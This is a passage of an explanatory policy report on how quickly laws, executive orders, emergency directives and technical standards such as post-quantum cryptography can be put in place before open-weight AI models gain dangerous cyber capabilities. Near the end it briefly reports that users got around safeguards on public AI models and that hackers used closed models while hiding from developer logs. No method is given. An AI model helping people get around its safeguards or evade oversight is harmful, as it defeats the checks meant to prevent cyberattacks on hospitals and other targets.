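Congress gave CISA two years to propose its rule on reporting cyber incidents and another 18 months to finish it, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Even on schedule, the rule would have taken three and a half years, far longer than any estimate of the open-weight lag.

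CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that CISA then planned public meetings for March 2026 but postponed them because the Department of Homeland Security had run out of funding. CISA held further meetings in June and aimed to finish in September.

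CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October. It was still there on 10 November, almost 56 months after the law was signed (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). If the review takes the usual two and a half months and the 60-day wait follows, companies would have to start reporting around mid-February 2027. Reporting could start sooner, since the White House has cleared many final rules in a few weeks (Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*).

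Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. On 9 November CISA introduced a reporting form that asks for more detail about how an attack worked. It could do this without waiting for the rule, but the form is still voluntary for hospitals and utilities.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect 359 days after it was introduced, just within the 12-month lag. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Wiener added the main duties for AI developers only in July 2025, so those duties took effect about six months after they were made public.

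The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 was quick partly because its main duties are in the law itself, so companies did not have to wait for an agency to write a rule. It also applies to few companies and requires relatively little of them. A developer that publishes its plans and reports incidents can still release a dangerous model's weights.

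Earlier work helped too. Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, which shaped SB 53. California took about 23 months from the first bill, nearly twice the long lag. As with the COVID-19 vaccines, leaving out the earlier preparation makes the process look faster.

### Orders that work in days

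Governments also have tools that skip most of these steps. They differ in whom they can bind.

| Tool | Time until the first duty | Whom it can bind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Days to weeks | Federal agencies, and private companies where Congress has already given the president the power | The next president can cancel it |
| CISA emergency directive | Hours to days | Federal civilian agencies | CISA cannot force agencies to comply |
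| Interim final rule | Weeks to months | Anyone the agency already has the power to regulate | A court can suspend it |

An executive order mainly directs the government itself, but President Biden's October 2023 order on AI also used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

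CISA's emergency directives are faster still. On 17 December 2021, about a week after the Log4j flaw became public, CISA gave federal agencies six days to find affected systems that were open to the internet and update them or take them offline. The directive did not apply to private organizations such as private hospitals.

Even federal agencies often fail to comply with CISA's orders. A December 2024 directive gave them six months, the length of the middle lag, to adopt secure settings for cloud services. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed the deadline and 78 were still not fully compliant in February 2026. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. An agency counted as noncompliant if it missed a single required setting, so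 many may have been better protected than the figures suggest. But the missing settings included basic ones, such as requiring more than a password to log in.

An interim final rule can bind private companies. An agency with a good reason not to wait can publish one without a proposal and collect comments afterwards. GAO's later *Federal Rulemaking*, which has the same title as the 2009 study, covers 128 major rules that agencies issued by this or a similar shortcut between January 2013 and January 2025. Of these, 55 dealt with COVID-19. Agencies issued 45 such rules in 2020, compared with 3 to 10 a year before the pandemic, so they can use the shortcut heavily in an emergency.

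An emergency doesn't give an agency new powers. On 9 September 2021 President Biden announced two vaccine requirements, one for companies with at least 100 employees and one for staff at health facilities that receive federal insurance payments. The responsible agencies published both as emergency measures 57 days later. In January 2022 the Supreme Court suspended the requirement for large companies because Congress had not given the workplace safety agency such broad power over public health. On the same day it let the health-staff requirement stand because the law already allowed the health department to set conditions for those payments.

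A government order can restrict access to a closed AI model within hours. Anthropic complied with the June 2026 order on foreign access to its models the day it arrived. No government could restrict GLM-5.3 this way once its weights were out. According to the post on jyn.dev, even a ban on hosting GLM-5.3-flash would likely achieve little, because people would repost the file on file-sharing sites.

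### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives agencies 30 or 60 days for most tasks.

Within 30 days, CISA had to issue directives to protect civilian federal systems. It also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest AI models where appropriate. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and decide which patches to distribute first. Project Glasswing's backlog shows why the findings need checking.

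Within 60 days, agencies had to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber skills. They also had to design a scheme that would let developers give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This early access would give defenders up to an extra month to adapt if officials used it to warn them.

The last of these deadlines was 1 August, 27 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. An executive order can therefore schedule a full set of government tasks within the window, though the president's deadlines don't show what the agencies delivered.

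The order compels only federal agencies. Developers and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using the scheme to create a licensing requirement for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to join. A Chinese open-weight developer such as Z.ai has little obvious reason to give the US government early access.

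The order also provides no new money. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year. The order required officials to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for detecting flaws, but not for money to repair a hospital's machines. The post on jyn.dev calls the order "unfunded and voluntary". That is fair for hospitals and local governments, but federal agencies must carry out their tasks with whatever money they have.

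### Granting powers in advance

Law is most likely to be too slow when lawmakers start from nothing after a threat appears. Suppose a closed model comes out on day 0, officials recognise the threat on day 30, and attackers have an open-weight equivalent on day 180. A new rule that takes the Cato Institute's median of 401 days arrives on day 431, 251 days late. If an agency can update an existing rule in 90 days, the update arrives on day 120, 60 days before attackers have the open-weight model.

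The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and it lets the Commission change that threshold without a new law. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a change, and they can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also classify an individual model as posing a systemic risk based on the model's capabilities.

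CISA can create new duties even faster by adding entries to its list of flaws that attackers are using. Since November 2021, a standing directive has required federal agencies to fix each flaw on the list by a set date.

Thresholds like the AI Act's go out of date because, as Toner argued, reaching a given level of performance takes less and less computation, so a later model may be just as dangerous after much less training. California's SB 53, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, has the same problem. A state department will recommend updates each year, but the legislature has to pass them. Executive Order 14409 avoids a fixed number by letting the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, based on the classified test.

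How much a delay matters also depends on what the rule regulates. A rule that restricts the release of a dangerous model has to be in force before anyone publishes the weights, but one that makes power companies test their defences is useful even if it arrives late, whichever model an attacker has. For this reason, jyn.dev recommends that governments require regular testing and accountability, and avoid naming particular models or techniques. Regulators could build on existing rules for banks and power companies, but the post notes that US telecoms companies have no unified mandatory cybersecurity standards. Rules for them would probably take much longer.

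### The case for slower procedure

The AI Act would have been worse if the EU had quickly adopted the Commission's first draft. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models; Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations. If the original draft had become law in 2022, it would have covered CV-sorting software but not the models that now matter most for hacking.

Consultation can also reveal practical problems that officials have overlooked. Mascellino reports that many comments on the US incident reporting rule asked CISA to match it to other federal reporting rules. A utility under attack has few staff to spare, and filling in several incompatible forms would take them away from stopping the intruder. Other comments asked for a narrower scope, which would reduce the burden but might also leave CISA unaware of some attacks.

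Review by a second office also changes rules. In GAO's 2009 study, the White House reviewed 12 of the 16 rules, and 10 of those changed, five in the text of the regulation. One change cut how long makers of dietary supplements had to keep samples, from three years to two. Whether that was an improvement depends on how one weighs the cost of storage against the value of the samples.

Agencies do less analysis when they hurry. They reported the economic effects of only 66 per cent of the expedited rules in GAO's later review, and were less likely to do so for the COVID-19 rules. The last 120 days of a presidency raise similar worries, when agencies have published about 2.5 times as many rules as usual, according to GAO's overview of rulemaking.

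A long procedure does not guarantee a good or lasting law. The AI Act took 39 months to enter into force, and the EU still had to amend it within two years. Part of the delay to the incident reporting rule came from a funding dispute, which did not improve the text.

Agencies can keep some of the benefits of consultation by asking for comments after a rule takes effect. They asked for comments on 99 per cent of the interim final rules in GAO's later review, and received them on 94 per cent. Companies then have to comply with a rule that may still change, but the protection starts while officials are still correcting the rule's mistakes.

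## Writing and adopting technical standards

The EU postponed the first of the AI Act's high-risk rules by 16 months, partly because the technical standards behind them were not ready. A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together or meet the same level of safety. It protects people only once companies build it into products and people use them, so the defence time includes both agreeing the text and getting it used. For post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers, agreeing the text took nearly eight years, and the US government has given its agencies until 2035 to adopt it.

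Most internet traffic relies on public-key cryptography for two jobs. Key agreement lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key for encrypting their messages. Digital signatures prove the origin of things such as software updates and the certificates that identify websites. The usual methods are RSA, which an attacker could break by factoring a very large number, and elliptic curves, which depend on a different mathematical problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Post-quantum methods rely on other problems that, as far as anyone knows, a quantum computer could not solve in a useful time.

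### From a call for proposals to a standard

The US standards agency, NIST, announced its plan in February 2016 and asked for proposals that December. The dates below come from NIST's timeline and a longer one by the security company Encryption Consulting.

| Date | Step | Months since the call |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2016 | NIST formally calls for proposals | 0 |
| 30 November 2017 | Submissions close, and 69 qualify | 11 |
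| July 2022 | NIST selects its first four algorithms | 67 |
| August 2023 | NIST publishes drafts of three standards | 80 |
| 13 August 2024 | NIST publishes the final versions | 92 |

The last step alone, from public drafts to final text, took about as long as the 12-month lag. The three standards cover key agreement (ML-KEM) and signatures (ML-DSA and SLH-DSA). NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* lists a fourth standard, based on an algorithm selected in 2022, as still in development. In March 2025, NIST chose another algorithm, HQC, as a backup for ML-KEM.

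The long process gave cryptographers time to attack the candidates. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to break Rainbow, a signature finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, which NIST had just kept for further study, in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had standardised either one in 2020, companies that had adopted it would have had to replace it.

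### Official deadlines and measured use

A June 2026 executive order gives US agencies until 2035 to finish the migration, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The most important systems must switch to post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031. The National Security Agency (NSA) has an earlier deadline for classified and military networks. New equipment for those networks generally has to support the agency's approved algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

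Key agreement comes first because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later. A forged signature is useful only once someone can forge it. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years that migration takes, and z the years until attackers can break the old encryption. Some secrets will leak if

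x + y > z

If a hospital must protect records for 10 years and needs 3 years to migrate its encryption, the records are safe only if the old encryption lasts at least 13 more years. A lag of a few months barely changes that total, and upgrading later does not protect traffic that an attacker has already recorded.

Key agreement has moved quickly. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of human connections to Cloudflare's network now use post-quantum key agreement. 杨's *Cloudflare 计划 2027 年全面转向后量子加密* (2026), a Chinese-language report, dates that figure to 1 December 2026 and adds that Cloudflare has offered post-quantum encryption since 2022. Reaching that share therefore took about four years from the first offer, or 28 months from the final standard. The figure excludes automated traffic and covers a single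 network whose operator was keen to switch, so the share elsewhere is probably lower.

Cloudflare could start deploying post-quantum encryption two years before the standard was final because it used a hybrid, which combines an elliptic-curve method with a post-quantum one. An attacker has to break both, so a flaw in the draft would have left users no worse off than before. Browsers that support the new method received it in an automatic update, and those that lack it use the old one.

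Signatures are much further behind, and the same connections still use older certificates to prove a website's identity. An ML-DSA signature is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and each connection carries several. Browser makers plan to reduce the amount of data with Merkle tree certificates. The issuer signs one short summary of a large batch of certificates, and each website sends a compact proof that its certificate is in the batch. The specification is still a draft, but Google is already testing it with certificate issuers and expects the certificates to be available very early in 2027. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue them by the end of March.

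### What the AI results affect

Between early November and 5 December 2026, AI companies announced three sets of results against different kinds of cryptography.

| Announcement | What is weaker | Practical effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, early November | RSA with 1,024-bit keys | A risk to old systems that still use such keys |
| Anthropic, 30 November | The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | None |
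| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Some widely used cryptography, which they did not name | No immediate threat, according to both companies |

Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, found both weaknesses within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk. NIST told US agencies to stop signing with 1,024-bit RSA after 2013, and public websites stopped using it at about the same time, so the work mainly threatens owners who still use it 13 years later.

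Sandle (2026), in *Q&A*, describes Anthropic's November result as a theoretical quantum attack set out in four papers. It concerns structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, so the two standards are presumably ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Independent cryptographers found that the method needs far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical (Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) adds that the attack would take longer than the life of the galaxy on quantum computers that do not exist. Anthropic said only that the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices. SLH-DSA and HQC do not use lattices, which is a good reason to keep them available.

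The results that the companies have not described are more worrying. On 2 December the NSA (2026) disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

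Neither the companies nor the government has named an algorithm, but there are clues. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) quotes Mozilla describing an advance in "classical" cryptanalysis, meaning that the attack would need no quantum computer. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, inferred from the NSA's list of algorithms to look for that the agency was warning about 256-bit elliptic curves. The next day Google announced that Chrome would reject certificate issuers that use one such curve, P-256.

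Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which the government had briefed, gave broader advice, telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is at risk (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet migrate, so it apparently does not expect every form of RSA to fail soon. The best guess from outside is that P-256 is the affected method, though the NSA's guidance does not say that anyone has broken or weakened the methods on its list.

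### Plans that changed within days

Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for full migration to post-quantum cryptography from 2029 to 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI moved theirs from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, endorsed the government's call for speed. In its announcement, the NSA asked for faster work but set no new dates.

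Chrome's change has the nearest deadline. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, says that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will show a full-page warning on any website whose certificate comes from an issuer with a P-256 key. That gives issuers 102 days, slightly more than the short lag of 3 months.

The deadline looks achievable because few organisations have to do the work. Hurst counted 340 affected issuing certificates, belonging to 8 of the 43 certificate authorities that Chrome trusts. About 23 per cent of unexpired website certificates depend on them, and Google's authority, Sectigo and SSL.com account for nearly all of that share. Most of these website certificates will expire before the deadline, so websites will get replacements at their normal renewal, often without anyone noticing.

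Certificate authorities are unevenly prepared. SSL.com has 48 elliptic-curve issuing certificates with curves larger than P-256 and 4 with P-256. Google has 9 with P-256 and none with a larger curve. Hurst, who founded Google's authority, says the smaller curve made websites faster. Experts expected a quantum computer to break both sizes together, so they saw no security benefit in the larger one. They were not planning for a classical advance that might weaken the smaller curve first.

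This is an interim step to stronger versions of old methods, and full post-quantum certificates will come later. Chrome will still accept a P-256 key in a website's own certificate, and the rule does not cover private certificate authorities that companies run for their own networks.

The companies' new dates are tight compared with the open-weight lag, and the government's are far too late. Raschka, who measured the lag after reading the cryptography announcements, also found a 175-day lag at release for Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model. If a closed model with the relevant skill had come out on 5 December, a 175-day lag would end in late May 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI might finish a month after that, and Cloudflare seven months after. US agencies might finish their most important systems several years after.

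In practice, it is harder to estimate how much time defenders have. The models are unreleased, which delays the start of the lag, but the companies are also withholding the dates of their discoveries. Once someone publishes or leaks a mathematical method, an attacker can use it without a strong model. A rival laboratory could also find the method independently, as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

### How web encryption spread

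Web encryption shows how much faster adoption can go once it becomes easy. Netscape introduced the technology in the mid-1990s, but 20 years later most page loads were still unencrypted. A website's owner had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, opened to the public on 3 December 2015 with free certificates that a website's software could obtain and renew automatically.

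About 40 per cent of pages loaded in Firefox were encrypted at that time. The share was 58 per cent by June 2017 and 81 per cent by February 2020, according to Let's Encrypt, using Mozilla's data. Chrome added pressure by labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure", starting in January 2017 with pages that asked for passwords or card numbers and extending the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018. Hosting companies also switched on encryption for many customers at once, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from each cause.

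The encrypted share of page loads grew fastest in 2017, when it rose by about 21 percentage points. Even at that rate, encryption would not have spread from a minority of page loads to nearly all of them within the 12-month lag.

### The European standards for AI

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. They had until 30 April 2025. The first public draft, on quality management, came out on 30 October 2025, six months after the standards were due.

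That October the two bodies also agreed to let a draft skip the final vote if it did well in the public consultation. They hoped to publish the main standards by the end of 2026, about 43 months after the request. After publication, the Commission must still list a standard in the EU's Official Journal before companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the AI Act. None of the ten standards had been listed when the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules.

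A code of practice for general-purpose models, which is less formal than a standard, took much less time. Independent experts began work on it on 30 September 2024, with comments from about a thousand participants, and published a first draft 45 days later. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, after 283 days. It missed its legal deadline by more than two months, but the work still took less time than the 12-month lag. The code covers risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

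The code is voluntary, and a developer that does not sign it can show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French open-weight developer Mistral signed it, while Meta refused. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

### What makes adoption fast or slow

| Change | Who has to act | Penalty for delay | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
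| Dropping P-256 issuers | Eight certificate authorities | Full-page browser warning | 102 days, as planned |
| Post-quantum key agreement | Browser makers and server operators | None for most websites | 73% of human connections to Cloudflare after 28 months |
| Encrypting web pages | Millions of website owners, many through a hosting company | "Not secure" label | From 40% to 81% of Firefox page loads in just over four years |
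| Post-quantum signatures in devices | Manufacturers and every owner | Exclusion from some government purchases | Often the lifetime of the device |

The number of organisations that have to act seems to matter most. When three certificate authorities change their practice, nearly a quarter of the web's certificates change with them. Automatic updates have a similar effect, because a browser company's decision reaches hundreds of millions of people without their having to decide anything.

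Whether early adopters of a standard gain anything depends on its compatibility with older systems. A server with hybrid key agreement still works with old browsers, so its owner loses little by switching first. By contrast, a computer with only an address from IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, cannot connect directly to one with only an old address, so companies had to run both systems and had little reason to hurry. The IPv6 specification dates from the 1990s, but at the start of 2025 fewer than half of Google's users were connecting over IPv6.

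Hardware limits how quickly defenders can adapt. Many devices check the signature on their own startup software with an algorithm fixed in a chip. The NSA warns that this algorithm may be difficult or impossible to update, so a pump controller bought today with a pre-quantum algorithm could remain vulnerable until someone replaces it. The agency advises requiring post-quantum signatures when buying equipment and leaving enough memory and processing power for later changes of algorithm.

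A penalty works only if people can comply. Chrome can threaten websites with a warning page because certificates with larger keys already exist. The EU also had a penalty, fines, but companies were still waiting for the standards explaining how to comply, and the EU moved the deadline. Setting a penalty before the standard is finished can therefore waste time.

### What an AI standard could achieve within the lag

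One AI standard has already spread within the middle lag of 6 months. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI announced support for it 121 days later, and Google followed in April 2025. Anthropic had written it without a formal committee, and a handful of companies could put it into products many developers used. The drawback of this speed was that the first version had no standard way for a remote service to check what a user was allowed to do, and Anthropic had to add one in March 2025.

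A defensive standard might specify how AI systems report the software flaws they find, so that maintainers can sort the reports and discard duplicates automatically. The cases above suggest how far such a standard could progress toward adoption.

| Result | Nearest example | Shortest reference lag it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A public draft | EU code of practice, 45 days | 3 months |
| Support from a few leading companies | Model Context Protocol, about 4 months | 6 months |
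| A finished voluntary code | EU code of practice, 9 months | 12 months |
| A formal standard | European AI standards, 43 months if on the revised schedule; NIST, 92 months | None |
| Use by most of the people who need it | Web encryption, more than a year even after certificates became free | None |

A project that waits for a formal standard before anyone uses its work will finish after all three lags have passed. One that puts a draft into a few widely used products could protect many people within 6 months, provided the products can later switch to a corrected version. A mistake in a draft reporting format would require some rework, but a mistake in a new encryption method could expose every message, which is why Cloudflare kept the old method running alongside the new one.

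## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A first version of six of the seven defences can be ready within the short lag of 3 months. The exception is a vaccine against a new pathogen. Most of the seven then need a year or more to protect the people and machines at risk.

| Defence | First version | Wide coverage | Slowest stage | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
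|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing open-source flaws | About 2 weeks for serious flaws fixed early | 12% of reported flaws fixed after 7 months | Human review and repair | Some of the worst flaws | A small minority of known flaws | More of the backlog, but not all |
| Browser updates | 1–2 days | Days to weeks | Waiting for a release and a restart | Hundreds of old flaws fixed | Faster release schedules | Some error-prone code rewritten |
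| Updates in organisations | Days on easy machines | Weeks for office computers, over a year for some infrastructure | Maintenance periods and old equipment | 79% of cases closed | 87% | 91% |
| Vaccines and drugs | 326 days for a vaccine | 18 months for half of people in rich countries, 3 years for a quarter in the poorest | Human trials, then delivery | First human trial of a vaccine | Trial results for an existing drug | First authorised vaccine |
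| DNA screening | 1–2 weeks for a software fix | Unfinished after 16 years | Bringing in suppliers that need not screen | A narrow software fix | New software at willing suppliers | A general fix, tested and offered |
| Legal rules | Days, for orders to agencies | Usually 1–4 years for duties on companies | Work before the proposal | Orders to agencies | Emergency rules under existing powers | A narrow law such as SB 53 |
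| Technical standards | 45 days for a draft | Years | Agreement, then adoption | A public draft | Support from a few large companies | A finished voluntary code |

The table uses the fastest cases on record for vaccines and laws but ordinary practice for updates, so it makes vaccines and laws look faster than they usually are.

Defences usually take longer when many people have to act separately. A few certificate authorities can take just months to replace keys that much of the web relies on, but thousands of hospitals and utilities each have to find their own maintenance period. Vaccine trials are an exception, because a single company can run one but still has to wait for infections.

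The defences also differ in how much they help if they arrive late. A late software update still blocks later attacks, but a rule against releasing a dangerous model achieves almost nothing once the weights are public.

### When new capabilities keep arriving

The table treats each dangerous capability as if it came alone. In practice closed models keep improving, so a new window opens while defenders are still working on the last threat. Let D be the defence time, W the usable window and T the time between new capabilities. If D is longer than W, each capability leaves D − W months in which attackers have it and the defence is unfinished. The average number of capabilities in that state at any moment is

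N = (D − W) / T

If a defence takes 12 months and the window is 5 months, each capability leaves 7 months of exposure. With a new capability every 4 months, N is 7 / 4, or 1.75. For example, capabilities that appear in months 0, 4 and 8 leave defenders exposed during months 5–12, 9–16 and 13–20. From month 9, if the pattern continues, defenders are exposed to two capabilities for three months out of every four and to one in the remaining month, which averages 1.75.

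| Change to the example | Exposure per capability | Average number at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 1.75 |
| A new capability every 8 months | 7 months | 0.88 |
| A window 2 months longer | 5 months | 1.25 |
| A defence time of 6 months | 1 month | 0.25 |
| A defence time of 24 months | 19 months | 4.75 |

Shortening the defence time by a month helps as much as lengthening the lag by a month. Defence times vary far more than the lag does, so there is usually more to gain from shortening them.

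An interval of four months is illustrative but plausible. IAPS cites a British government assessment that AI cyber capabilities are doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. However, not every doubling creates a threat that needs a new defence.

The formula also assumes that defenders can work on several threats at once. If one team does all the work and finishes each 12-month job before starting the next, it completes the first defence 7 months late, and the delay grows by 8 months with each later one. Open-source maintainers who asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly are in a similar position. Toner said she would not like our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, on top of economic and political turmoil.

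### Broad defences and early starts

A defence that works against many capabilities has to be built only once. In the same example, suppose a single 12-month project protects against the first capability and every later one. Defenders are exposed to the first for 7 months and to the second for only 3, because the project is already under way when the second appears. They are not exposed to the third or any later capability.

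Defenders can also finish on time by starting early. If they begin 7 months before anyone demonstrates the capability, the usable window grows from 5 months to 12, which is long enough. They can rarely start a narrow defence that early because they don't know what to defend against, but they can start a broad one without knowing this, so breadth and an early start often go together.

Air filters remove many airborne pathogens and are useful against ordinary flu. For software, Anthropic recommends secure default settings, login checks that require more than a password, and thorough logs, because these help even if a particular patch arrives late. In *a year to fix security*, jyn recommends memory-safe languages and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

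jyn also proposes a stricter version of Google's "Rule of 2". Google's rule says that a program should have at most two of three risky features: it handles data from strangers, it is written in a language that permits memory errors, or it runs outside a sandbox. jyn would allow only one. For example, one program could read data from the internet but have no access to the rest of the machine. It would pass a cleaned-up version to a second program that has such access but no network connection. An attacker who took over the first program would still have to get past the second, whichever flaw or model they had used.

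Removing old flaws may also protect against later models. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that Mythos Preview has found no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, and that Mozilla does not expect future models to discover entirely new forms of vulnerability. If Mozilla is right, a thorough search now would leave less for the next model to find. But GLM-5.3 later found a new Firefox flaw, which shows that even a long search with stronger models can miss some.

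But some broad defences take much longer to build. If a rewrite took 36 months instead of 12 and defenders did nothing else, the first eight capabilities would leave a combined 136 months of exposure. Separate 12-month defences leave 7 months each, so their total exposure would not exceed the rewrite's until the twentieth capability, roughly seven years after the start. Defenders therefore need to keep patching while they rebuild.

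### Should defenders get wider access?

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, argued in June 2026 that restrictions can delay the spread of advanced AI by a few months at best. Leading American companies already hide their models' full reasoning to make copying harder, and Anthropic does not serve customers in China, but he saw no sign that the gap had grown. Chinese developers have made real improvements of their own, and any developer can catch up more easily once someone has shown what is possible.

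Kapoor adds that people can improve a model that is already public by training it further, giving it more computing time or building a better harness, the software around the model. Aspen Digital supports the last point with a demonstration by Niels Provos, who used a harness to bring the cyber capabilities of frontier models within reach.

He concludes that governments should plan for advanced AI to be widely available, and use any months they gain to give defenders broad and deep access to it. A larger American lead would not by itself make anyone safer from hacking, because the risk depends on how capable the attackers' models are.

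AISI's finding that the cyber lag has narrowed fits Kapoor's view. But a few months can help a well-prepared defender such as Mozilla a great deal. Kapoor's argument is strong against depending on restrictions but weaker against using them to gain time.

Ee and Kraprayoon are more supportive of initially restricting access to new models. They accept that this delays the models' benefits, makes developers' claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They mainly object that neither Anthropic's small group of partners nor OpenAI's broader tiers of access came with a plan for organisations that can't use a model to protect themselves without help.

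They want a government-backed effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that paid to develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines. It would first choose which defenders to help. Developers, security companies and national laboratories would then turn the models into tools that a water utility or hospital could use, and test them on digital twins, which are software copies of real control systems. Finally, engineers would work inside the organisations that have none of their own. One existing programme, run by the US health research agency ARPA-H, is spending more than $40 million on automated tools that find and patch security flaws in hospital systems.

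Ee and Kraprayoon assumed, from past trends, that open-weight models lag by about eight months. An eight-month programme that began with the Mythos announcement would have finished more than three months after the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

Joshua Saxe argues most forcefully for wider access in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Hackers who used closed models had to hide from the developer, which kept logs that could later expose their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk, because a criminal group can run it privately on eight high-end chips. At almost the same time, the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off its strongest models for defenders. Saxe wants those models to reach security teams and the companies that make their tools, even if attackers sometimes get access too.

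Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, agrees that the restrictions risked wasting the time defenders had to adapt. He wants the government to pay for defenders' access where it stops being profitable for AI companies, and to keep limiting China's access to advanced chips. He also reports that the White House changed course because unauthorised people had reached restricted models and some users had got around the safeguards on public ones. Both problems show that wider access carries risks, and the first also shows that limiting access to a small group of approved users does not guarantee secrecy.

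Suppose, for example, that the lag is 6 months, and that recognition and attackers' adoption each take 1 month. Under restricted access, approved organisations have a usable window of 6 months for work that requires the model. Everyone else has to wait for the open-weight version, which leaves them 1 month. Now suppose that wider access helps rivals copy the model and cuts the lag to 4 months. Everyone then has 4 months, so the approved organisations lose 2 and the rest gain 3.

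Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on who is in the approved group. If its members write the software that everyone else uses, their 2 months may be worth more. It also depends on the safeguards, because wider access leaves no window if attackers can easily misuse the closed model itself. In May, Anthropic gave this as its reason for limiting Mythos Preview, saying that no company yet had strong enough safeguards. jyn opposes a complete ban on access to the strongest models but supports restricting them to approved organisations and individuals.

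### Protecting the most important systems first

The window can be useful even if defenders don't finish everything. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given degree. By that standard, a defence that covers a tenth of all systems can succeed if much of the expected harm would occur in those systems.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organisations, 50 run essential services. An attack on one of the 50 does 100 units of harm, and an attack on any other does 1 unit. If attackers choose targets at random, the average attack does 5.95 units of harm. If defenders fully protect the 50 and every attacker moves on to the other 950, the average falls to 1, a reduction of 83 per cent.

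Protecting 500 of the ordinary organisations instead could increase the harm. If all the attacks moved to the remaining 500 targets, the average harm would rise to 10.9 units, because the essential services would make up a tenth of those targets. In reality, some attackers would give up after failing, so the increase would be smaller.

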